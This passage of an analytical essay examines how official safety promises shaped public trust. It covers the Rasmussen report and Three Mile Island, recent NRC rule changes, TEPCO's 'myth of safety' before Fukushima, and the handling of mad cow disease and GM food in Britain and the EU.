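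The summary of Rasmussen's 1975 report compared reactors with familiar dangers. It estimated that an American had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors, and a one in 4,000 chance of being killed in a road accident. Critics attacked the comparisons, the data and the limited peer review. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, working for the NRC, praised the method but found that the report had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The main fault was therefore that Rasmussen's team claimed more precision than they could justify, though the risk might have been as small as they said.

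Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure and failed to close. As The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* recounts, the operators mistook the loss of water for a leak they already knew about, and part of the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped. Rasmussen's report had reached the public as a reassurance, but Wellock credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident, and engineers later came to regard it as the founding work of their field.

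In CBS News polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. By 1977 newspapers had already covered the emergency-cooling hearings and the dispute over Rasmussen's numbers, yet most people still wanted more reactors. This suggests that the AEC's conduct had not turned the country against nuclear power before the accident. The 1979 drop is consistent with a reaction to a broken expectation of safety, but the polls cannot distinguish that from simple fear of another accident.

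### Did the NRC inherit the AEC's distrust?

Congress split the AEC in 1974 to restore confidence. The NRC would only regulate, while promotion went to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department. But the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, and it had to publish and then partly disown a study the AEC had commissioned. Wellock says that by 1974 critics had also largely given up lobbying federal officials and were asking states and voters to block plants. In 1976, for example, California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste, and a better federal regulator could do little about such laws.

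This is good evidence that organised opponents held the AEC's record against the NRC. It is weaker evidence about the general public, and the CBS figure for 1977 suggests that most people were not yet hostile. After Three Mile Island, plant owners put more effort into running their reactors well and less into publicity, and the NRC adopted principles that included independence and openness. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, found the NRC among the sources that Americans rated highest for accurate information about nuclear energy. Bisconti cautions that people may have been reacting to an expert-sounding name rather than to anything they knew about the agency. Still, if the public once held the AEC's record against the NRC, there is little sign of it fifty years later.

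In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate for a national repository for spent reactor fuel. The mountain borders the range where the Atomic Energy Commission had exploded nuclear weapons while assuring people downwind that they had nothing to fear from the fallout. Nevada fought the repository for decades, the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and no spent fuel has gone there.

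Nevadans had good reason to distrust the AEC's successors, but they also had a grievance that concerned the legitimacy of the decision more than trust in the safety case. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and Congress had dropped the rival sites in other states without Nevada's consent. A second repository helps to separate the effect of distrust from the effect of this grievance. In 1999, the Department of Energy opened a deep repository for weapons waste near Carlsbad, New Mexico. New Mexico also had a long nuclear history, and its state government fought parts of the plan, but local leaders had sought the project. The comparison is imperfect because the waste there is less intensely radioactive than spent fuel, but it suggests that the department's inherited reputation was not enough to stop a repository where the community had asked for one.

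Most Americans want a permanent way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. World Nuclear News' *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal* (2026) reports a YouGov survey in which more than 80% said that finding one should be a national priority. Nevada objected to where the waste would go.

### Broken promises, the bomb and the price of reactors

The physicist M. V. Ramana told the National Academies workshop that governments and the industry had oversold nuclear power from the start as essential, cheap and safe, and had played down accidents or said they could not happen again. He added that overconfidence can make reactors more dangerous by encouraging poor design choices and inadequate safety studies. The AEC shifted research away from molten cores, which supports that part of his argument.

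Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, told the same workshop that fear of nuclear power had older origins. Stories about scientists unleashing terrible rays began soon after the discovery of radium, and Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb made the fear realistic. In Weart's account, people then came to associate power stations with the bomb. This helps explain why radiation frightens people more than coal smoke, which kills far more of them. If he is right, even honest officials would have faced much of the same resistance, and the case would fail Mahoney's requirement that the outcome not be explained by conditions that existed before the early events.

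But fear of weapons alone cannot explain the timing. It was intense in the 1950s, when reactors were popular, and most Americans still favoured new reactors in 1977. Weart also describes false assurance. He says the government's secretive "Father knows best" manner backfired, and that anger over fallout from weapons tests led to widespread distrust of the AEC. Some of the seemingly ancient dread of radiation may therefore come from memories of what officials said about fallout.

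Neither explanation accounts well for the collapse in reactor orders. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, when most of the public still favoured nuclear power. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. At 3% a year, for example, demand takes 23 years to double. Interest rates also rose, which made plants more expensive to finance. A $1 billion loan with no repayments during ten years of construction grows to $1.6 billion at 5% interest and to $3.1 billion at 12%. Utilities eventually cancelled all the reactors they had ordered after 1973.

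Wellock, too, says most plants are rejected or closed for economic reasons. The causes overlap, because lawsuits and new safety rules delayed construction, and delays were expensive when interest rates were high. Some of those rules addressed real defects, such as those the AEC's advisers had found in the 1960s. Distrust probably made American reactors more expensive and gave opponents more ways to stop them, but it is much less likely to have caused the decline by itself.

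### The recovery in support

American support for nuclear power has recovered considerably, which suggests that early deception did not permanently turn the country against it. The Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* found that about six in ten Americans supported more plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a November survey of 1,133 people, 58% supported nuclear power, the same as in 2025 and nine points more than in 2018. Bisconti's May 2026 survey, which was designed to find ways of strengthening support, found 77% in favour, after a long rise from about half in 1983. It reported no undecided group, which makes its figure look higher than those from other polls.

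Worry about energy seems to explain the recovery in support better than forgiveness does. Bisconti found that support tends to be highest when people worry about energy, and 86% of her respondents called energy a serious problem. Among those who called it very serious, 44% strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. Long safe operation may also have helped. In ecoAmerica's surveys since 2018, concern about health and safety has fallen by seven points and about waste by 12, though more than 70% of people still have each concern. Concern about cost has risen by five points to 70%, so people may now hold the old promise of cheap power against the industry more than the promise of safe power.

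Support for nuclear power has not become a mark of party identity either. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy, a smaller gap than for any of the other five energy sources in the poll. Support is weaker for nearby plants, however. In the same poll, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area and 45% favoured one. Opposition therefore led by 8 points, down from 13 to 29 points between 2001 and 2007.

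Support may also be shallow. In Bisconti's survey, 30% strongly favoured nuclear energy and 5% strongly opposed it, which leaves 65% in between. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news had more effect than good news mainly among people in the middle, so an accident could still change many minds. Reading favourable statements about nuclear energy, including some about safety, raised strong support by only three points. Bisconti suspects that talk of safety reminds people of danger.

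### Rewriting the rules

The government is now changing nuclear safety rules faster than at any time since the 1970s. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The NRC relaxed its procedure for mandatory licensing hearings (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026), and in July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). An October rule lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the government has already tested, but applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the test reactor that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

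The radiation rules have caused the sharpest dispute. The NRC has long required plants and hospitals to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, on the reasoning that any dose may raise the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Trump's order called this model scientifically unsound, but the NRC disagreed and kept it (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The agency nevertheless proposed dropping the requirement to minimise doses, arguing that people had come to read it as "as low as possible" and were spending money for little benefit. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). At that figure, a plant could decline to spend more than $520,000 to spare 100 workers one rem each.

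The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was removing ambiguity and not lowering the bar (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. But Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, pointed to a weakness in that defence. The American limit for workers is 5 rem a year, while the international recommendation averages 2. The NRC had earlier declined to match the recommendation partly because workers were already receiving less than that under the requirement the agency now wants to drop.

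The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of having "bent to political pressure". The NRC's decision to keep the radiation model suggests that it didn't simply obey. But even sound rules could damage public trust. If an accident followed, people would remember that the White House had set the deadlines, and the NRC would find it harder to claim the independence Congress meant it to have. The Energy Department took a larger risk with public trust in 2025, when it made a similar change for its own reactors without a public rulemaking. Faster reviews could, however, help the industry deliver reactors on time and at the promised price. Weart thinks this would build trust, and cost is the public concern that has grown.

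In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. That would free members from routine reviews and leave them room to examine emerging problems. But in 1966 the committee was reviewing permits for two plants that were mainly larger versions of familiar designs when it discovered that containment could fail.

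## Japan's promise of absolute nuclear safety and the Fukushima accident

After Three Mile Island, American plant owners grew more careful about promising safety, but Japanese utilities went on promising it for another thirty years. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and within an hour a tsunami had flooded the site and destroyed most of its backup power. The operators could no longer cool the fuel, and three reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later admitted that it had put off precautions partly because taking them would have made people doubt the plant was safe.

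### The promise to host towns

Japan sped up its nuclear programme after the oil crises of the 1970s. Towns agreed to host power stations partly for the jobs and for the grants that the government paid from 1974. Utilities also had to persuade residents that it was safe to live beside a reactor, and they did so partly through plant tours. In 2001 they aimed to bring a million visitors to their plants.

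TEPCO describes these tours in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). In its policy, the company acknowledged that nuclear power was dangerous and had to be controlled, but it preferred not to volunteer specific risks. Visitors therefore heard only that TEPCO had taken a series of safety measures and that the plant was safe on the whole. Some employees who took part later said they regretted calling the plant "absolutely safe". TEPCO concluded that it had gradually created a "myth of safety".

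TEPCO had reason to know that a severe accident, meaning one worse than a plant is designed to withstand, was possible. Between 1994 and 2002 it fitted its reactors with equipment for such accidents, including vents to relieve pressure in the containment. The equipment would have been pointless if severe accidents were impossible. Anyone at TEPCO who promised absolute safety was therefore dismissing a risk that was already evident, whether or not the company could have foreseen the tsunami.

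In 2012 a commission independent of the government's and parliament's inquiries blamed the poor preparation on "the trap of the absolute safety myth". Suzuki, in *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of a ten-year follow-up, explains that the myth had two layers: the industry and its allies had an interest in building reactors, and the wider public treated nuclear disaster as taboo. People gained a "small peace of mind" but lost their "great safety". On this account, deception only partly explains the myth, because many residents also preferred not to discuss an accident.

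### When a precaution looks like an admission

In its first full account of the accident, published in June 2012, TEPCO said its employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Takafumi Anegawa, one of its engineers, thought the company could never run a reactor again if it regretted so little, and he started a second review on his own initiative. According to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, other departments fiercely opposed the review because an admission of human error would "sell out" former managers who might be sued. The company, by then largely under government control, eventually adopted Anegawa's version as its 2013 report.

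The report explains why staff who saw a danger might keep quiet about it. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. TEPCO has told residents that the plant is safe as it stands.
2. If it adds protection against a severe accident, it implies that the plant was unsafe without it.
3. Residents and regulators will then demand perfect protection, which nobody can provide.
4. The reactors may have to stay shut until the work is finished.
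5. It is therefore better not to raise the subject.

Lawsuits made it even riskier for utilities to admit a new danger. Opponents of the Ikata plant in western Japan had sued to have its permit revoked. The Supreme Court rejected their case in 1992, but it held that courts should judge a reactor's safety review by current science rather than by what was known when the government granted the permit. A utility that admitted a new danger could therefore give its opponents evidence. TEPCO says the utilities' trade association opposed compulsory severe-accident measures partly because it feared their effect on such lawsuits.

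By November 2010, this way of thinking had changed what TEPCO meant by risk. A committee on nuclear risks discussed severe accidents that month, but the danger it recorded was that regulators might demand expensive equipment and revive a lawsuit. It did not present a scenario in which such an accident happened.

### Tsunami defences, backup power and evacuation

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body said that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. For its Fukushima plant, TEPCO was relying on a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which gave a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. In 2008 a calculation based on the government body's view gave a height of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was only 10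 metres above sea level.

TEPCO's tsunami specialists began planning a seawall and a breakwater. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old figure for tsunami height while the engineering society studied the question. Okuyama reconstructs what followed from evidence in later trials. One of the specialists testified that he "lost heart", and the head of their group saw the decision as "buying time". A senior manager told prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling them. The decision left the wave height unsettled, and when the group tried again in 2009, a colleague objected that TEPCO could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for an undecided height.

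The company did not publish the 15.7-metre figure. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, its engineers asked officials to change a draft government report that readers could take to mean huge earthquakes had struck the region repeatedly. The officials added to the draft that there was too little data to tell.

The plant's backup power was equally neglected. Japan's parliament appointed a commission, known as NAIIC, to investigate the accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had told utilities they did not need to consider a total loss of power because it was unlikely. NISA then asked the utilities to write the justification for this.

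In 1999, a flood knocked out power at the Le Blayais plant in France. TEPCO says it was reluctant to ask whether the same could happen in Japan because new equipment would cost money and it might lose a permit if it admitted the possibility. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, but TEPCO missed the significance of the order. When the tsunami came, its staff improvised with fire engines and temporary batteries. Under the American measures, they would have prepared to do much the same.

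The promise also affected evacuation planning. In 2006, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, began revising its emergency guidelines to meet international standards. According to NAIIC, the Safety Commission feared that residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe would worry if they learned they needed more protection, and that their worry would turn into opposition to a plan to burn plutonium fuel. The revision was still unfinished in March 2011.

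The delay harmed residents. In NAIIC's survey of evacuated households, which received 10,633 replies, fewer than 15% of respondents had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10% had been told an accident was possible. When the government ordered people within three kilometres to leave on the first evening, only a fifth of the host town's residents knew about the accident. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation.

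### Promise, cost or capture?

Cost would have discouraged some of these measures even without a promise of absolute safety. TEPCO estimated that a seawall would cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Scandals over falsified inspection records and an earthquake in 2007 had kept reactors idle, and managers were pressing for more running time. The company admits that it would spend tens of billions of yen repairing cracks that could force a long shutdown, even when the repairs did little for safety, yet it did not make its battery rooms watertight. The promise to the public does not explain that choice well, because few residents would have noticed a watertight door.

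NAIIC put more weight on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to supervise it. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it let TEPCO postpone its deadline for an earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016. But NAIIC also found that regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. Even an honest regulator with no ties to the industry might have found that commitment awkward to abandon.

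Evacuation planning is the best evidence that the promise itself did harm. The commission responsible for the evacuation guidelines didn't sell electricity, and it could have improved them without requiring a seawall or a reactor shutdown. It hesitated largely because residents had already been told that nuclear plants were absolutely safe.

TEPCO's admissions deserve some caution, because the company wrote them after the accident and fear of alarming the public is a more sympathetic motive than saving money. But TEPCO also admitted to fearing lawsuits, which is unflattering, and it repeatedly cited cost in its 2013 report.

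The promise made it harder for TEPCO to prepare for the worst, but it did not prevent every precaution. After 2002 TEPCO raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight to meet the engineering society's new estimate, which it could present as routine compliance. Japan Atomic Power, which had the same regulator and the same reassuring message to defend, went further. It built a higher wall around the seawater pumps at its Tokai No. 2 plant after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was not quite finished in March 2011, but it protected enough of the pumps to keep the reactor cool. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed the disaster on Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority, but those habits can't explain why the two companies acted differently.

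### Could TEPCO have foreseen the tsunami?

Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the executives could have foreseen the danger. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have predicted so large a tsunami. A higher court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made them final in 2025 for Muto and the other surviving defendant. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, the district court ruled in 2022 that the government's 2002 earthquake assessment had been reliable enough to require action. It ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025.

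The Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the state did not owe evacuees compensation. It held that the actual tsunami was so much larger than the one in the forecast that defences built to the forecast would probably not have prevented the accident. This is an important objection to the claim that TEPCO would have prevented the accident by building the wall in 2008. It is less of an objection to watertight rooms and spare batteries, which could have helped even if water came over a wall.

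None of these rulings shows that the promise of absolute safety was justified. The criminal court had to decide whether particular people had a legal duty to act on an uncertain estimate. Even if a company has good reason to doubt a forecast of a 15.7-metre wave, that doubt does not justify telling visitors that a severe accident cannot happen.

The threat of liability continued to discourage candour after the accident. In its *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2013), TEPCO called Fukushima an accident that "should have been avoided". Yet Okuyama found that years later the company was still telling courts that its earlier tsunami precautions had been appropriate.

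### A regulator that would not promise safety

In 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Congress had separated regulation from promotion in the United States nearly four decades earlier, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRA's new standards, which took effect in 2013, also apply to existing reactors and require operators to prepare for severe accidents.

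TEPCO had feared that any new defence would alarm people living near its plants. Once the promise of absolute safety had collapsed, the company could add precautions quickly, and it needed visible ones to have any hope of restarting its reactors. By June 2013 it had completed a flood barrier at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the Sea of Japan coast. The barrier reached 15 metres above sea level, although the design tsunami there was only 3.3 metres high.

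The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, tried to avoid repeating the promise of absolute safety. When the first reactors passed the review in 2014, he said the authority had checked that they met the standards but that he would not call them safe. He also insisted on meeting utilities in public. He told the ten-year review that closed meetings would arouse suspicion, and that utilities "couldn't say anything peculiar" in open ones.

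Suzuki argues that a new safety myth has grown up anyway. He compares the NRA to a teacher who sets and marks the utilities' homework, and says everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Utility executives told the review that once a plant meets a requirement, neither the utility nor the NRA sees much need to improve it further. If the NRA has overlooked a danger, nobody else has a strong reason to look for it. Local governments are in a similar position because they have to write the evacuation plans, and a plan that satisfies the reviewers may still fail in an accident that nobody anticipated.

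Suzuki would prefer the NRA to set goals, let each operator propose how to meet them, and discuss problems with operators more freely. He thinks few companies will ask for a rule change in front of an audience that already distrusts them. There is a strong argument for Tanaka's position, however, because private dialogue with utilities was one way the industry captured NISA. Some complaints about strict rules also come from companies that have to pay for them. The NRA has not always followed its own principle of openness. Suzuki cites press reports that its members met officials privately to settle a policy on volcanic ash before discussing it in public.

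The NRA's ability to act against a plant it has already approved is the best test of whether it has bound itself. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down an approved reactor because the company had missed the deadline for building a backup control facility against terrorist attacks. In 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga No. 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. NISA would probably have found both decisions hard to make. Suzuki's argument seems stronger as a criticism of politicians, who have described the standards as the strictest in the world and presented the NRA's approval as settling the matter.

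### Restarts in 2026

Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* that 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have restarted. The fifteenth, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6, returned to service early in 2026 and is the first TEPCO has restarted since the accident. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more reactors restarted, and a global oil crisis has made the case for them more urgent.

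National opinion had moved before that crisis. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51% in favour of restarting reactors and 42% against. It was the newspaper's first poll since the accident to show majority support. As in the United States, worry about energy seems a more likely reason for the shift than forgiveness.

Distrust of TEPCO has lasted longer. In a survey published in 2025 by Niigata prefecture, where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is located, about 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The governor and the prefectural assembly still approved the restart. Memories of the old promise are only one possible reason for the worry, because TEPCO has since had other problems. Security failures at the plant led the NRA to bar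 the company from operating it between 2021 and 2023. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor there after finding a construction problem. Two months earlier, *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken* (Ziegler, 2026) had described the government's wider nuclear plans as stalling after delays and a data scandal.

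Courts have also begun to examine the evacuation planning that officials once neglected. In 2021 the Mito District Court barred the Tokai No. 2 plant from operating because it found the plans for evacuating the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres inadequate. The plant's operator appealed.

The government will next need to ask the public to accept a site for nuclear waste. Japan has no permanent site for its spent fuel, and the storage pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full in about five years. The government is considering Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island, but Yamaguchi reports that its arbitrary handling of nuclear waste in the past has caused scepticism. A repository would itself be a safety measure, and the restarted reactors depend on one. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's general manager said that without firm plans for the fuel, power generation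 "will stall sooner or later".

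## Mad cow disease and genetically modified crops in Europe

British ministers took precautions against mad cow disease, unlike the Japanese utilities, which put off precautions that might have contradicted their promise of safety. But the ministers talked about beef in a way that made the precautions seem unnecessary. After the disease turned out to have killed people, opponents of genetically modified (GM) food could point to a recent official assurance that had proved wrong. Many politicians and commentators have since blamed mad cow disease for Europe's rejection of GM crops, but opinion surveys from the period give that explanation only limited support.

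### How ministers used the Southwood report

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It had spread through feed made from the remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked a committee under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger. The committee had no direct evidence about the risk to people, so it reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any known harm to people who ate them.

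In its February 1989 report, the committee judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but warned that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". That estimate was defensible given the thin evidence. The committee's advice was less consistent, since it wanted manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food but saw no need to protect anybody else. Ministers went further in November 1989 and banned the brain, spinal cord and other high-risk organs of cattle from all human food.

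In public, ministers and officials quoted Southwood's estimate as if it were established fact and usually left out the warning. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar brain disease. Scrapie had never been known to infect cats, so this suggested that BSE might not behave like scrapie. The chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. As late as December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from eating beef.

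On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The new form has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

### The Phillips Inquiry

A new government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found a policy of "sedation", meant to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, and called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The inquiry did not accept that ministers had lied.

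The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that officials never told the public that human infection had come to look more likely, although they did not conceal the growing knowledge about BSE. Some of their statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses removed the dangerous organs. People therefore believed that BSE could not infect them, and the Inquiry considered this a significant reason why they felt betrayed in March 1996.

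The missing condition also mattered inside slaughterhouses. If beef is safe only because workers cut out the spinal cord, they have to do it properly every time, but the job looks like a formality to anyone who believes BSE is harmless to people. In 1995 government inspectors found carcasses leaving slaughterhouses with pieces of spinal cord still attached, and Phillips thought that the official line had encouraged this carelessness. No one knows how many infections it caused, though Dorrell's advisers believed the first ten victims had probably caught the disease before the offal ban.

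Some warnings about BSE were alarmist, or seemed so. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, said that Britain could lose a generation if the worst fears came true, and MPs ridiculed him. He was right that people could catch the disease, but far fewer died than in his worst case, which he had presented as a possibility rather than a prediction. Ten years later scientists were still unsure how many people would eventually die, and one team put the upper limit at 136,000.

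### Two new food agencies

The Ministry of Agriculture had been responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had been responsible for both the reactor industry and reactor safety. Tony Blair's government transferred food safety to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, some months before Phillips reported. The agency publishes its advice to ministers, and its board meets in public.

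Sir John Krebs, the first chairman of the Food Standards Agency, welcomed the BSE inquiry's report by pledging that the public would never again be denied vital information about food risks, Just Food reported. The pledge didn't quite address the main fault over BSE, which was the failure to explain how the facts had changed the odds, rather than secrecy about the facts themselves. It would also be hard for any agency to keep. Still, the agency seems to have escaped the agriculture ministry's poor reputation. In its own surveys since 2020, roughly seven in ten of those who know something about it have said they trust it to do its job. It had more trouble over GM food. A 2005 review reported that many of the people consulted thought the agency leaned towards GM crops and against organic farming.

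The European Union (EU) had similar reasons for reform. In 1997 a committee of the European Parliament accused the European Commission, the EU's executive, of putting the beef market ahead of public health, and in 1999 Belgium had a scandal over dioxin in animal feed. The EU then set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions, but the Commission and national governments decide what to allow. This division was meant to keep commercial and political pressure out of the science. It also left governments free to disregard EFSA's conclusions about GM crops, and they often have.

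### Tomato paste and soya

In February 1996, a few weeks before Dorrell's announcement, two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes. The tomatoes kept longer and cost less to process, and a 170-gram tin sold for 29 pence, the same price as 142 grams of ordinary paste. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins over the next three years, and in some stores the GM paste outsold the ordinary kind. These sales suggest that BSE had not made the British refuse everything officials approved.

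GM soya arrived from the United States that autumn. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, had altered it to survive a weedkiller that Monsanto also made. The EU had approved imports in April 1996, two weeks after Dorrell's announcement. Only about 2% of the American crop was GM, but traders mixed it with the rest and refused to separate it. Soya was an ingredient in perhaps 60% of processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid it, and foods containing GM soya were not labelled as such. Monsanto maintained that the beans were equivalent to ordinary ones and that a label would serve no purpose.

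Choice and direct benefit to consumers may help explain why the public reacted differently to genetically modified tomato paste and soya. Both products reached the same public in the same year, under the same government, but buyers of the tomato paste had a choice and got more for their money, while the benefit of the soya went to farmers.

### The Pusztai affair and the supermarkets

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He added that it was unfair to use citizens as guinea pigs. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. Scientists had given them a snowdrop gene for a protein that deters insects.

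Pusztai had not yet published the work. His institute first praised him, then suspended him and said he had muddled his results. He had to retire soon afterwards. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and British newspapers ran stories about "Frankenstein food" for weeks. Blair's office said the prime minister was happy to eat GM food himself, which invited comparison with Gummer's burger.

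The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed Pusztai's study in June 1999 and found flaws in its design, execution and analysis. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October, reporting an effect on the gut lining in groups of six rats. The GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in starch and protein content, so the new gene might not have been the cause. The results did not support a warning about food on sale. But the institute's treatment of Pusztai made it easy to believe there was a cover-up, and readers who remembered BSE could not easily tell whether the study was weak or had been suppressed.

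Supermarkets then ended the experiment with labelled products. The frozen-food chain Iceland had removed GM ingredients from its own brands in 1998, the larger chains followed in the spring of 1999, and the tomato paste was gone by the end of that year. Dropping GM ingredients could be profitable even if most customers were indifferent. Suppose 15 shoppers in 100 refuse GM ingredients and the other 85 don't care. A chain that spends a little more on non-GM ingredients keeps all 100, but one that doesn't may lose 15 to a competitor. A small minority can therefore get GM products withdrawn for everyone, provided that avoiding GM ingredients is cheap. Each chain that switched also made it more awkward for the others to keep using GM ingredients, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

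### Moratorium, labels and GM Nation

The EU authorised no new GM plants between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed this moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and other governments made similar but weaker pledges. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

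New EU regulations took full effect in April 2004. Food must carry a GM label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a GM crop, even if the food is a refined oil with no detectable altered DNA. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label, and Europeans have continued to eat them in large quantities. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM and nearly all for animal feed.

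In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?*, with hundreds of public meetings and more than 36,000 returned questionnaires. Over half of the respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, but they had chosen to take part, so their views may not have been typical. Researchers at the University of East Anglia surveyed 1,363 people at about the same time and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against. This undecided group resembles the people in the middle whom Poortinga and Pidgeon found most affected by bad news.

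The debate's organisers also reported strong distrust of government and of multinational companies. In 2004, ministers approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, but its maker, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks.

### What each side promised

In 1998 Monsanto ran newspaper advertisements in Britain, one of which read, "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them. Food biotechnology will." The Advertising Standards Authority upheld some of the complaints about the campaign, finding among other things that it gave a misleading impression of how widely regulators had approved certain crops. Monsanto's crops at the time helped farmers control weeds and insects, and much of the harvest fed livestock. The company had oversold a benefit, as Lewis Strauss did when he forecast electricity too cheap to meter.

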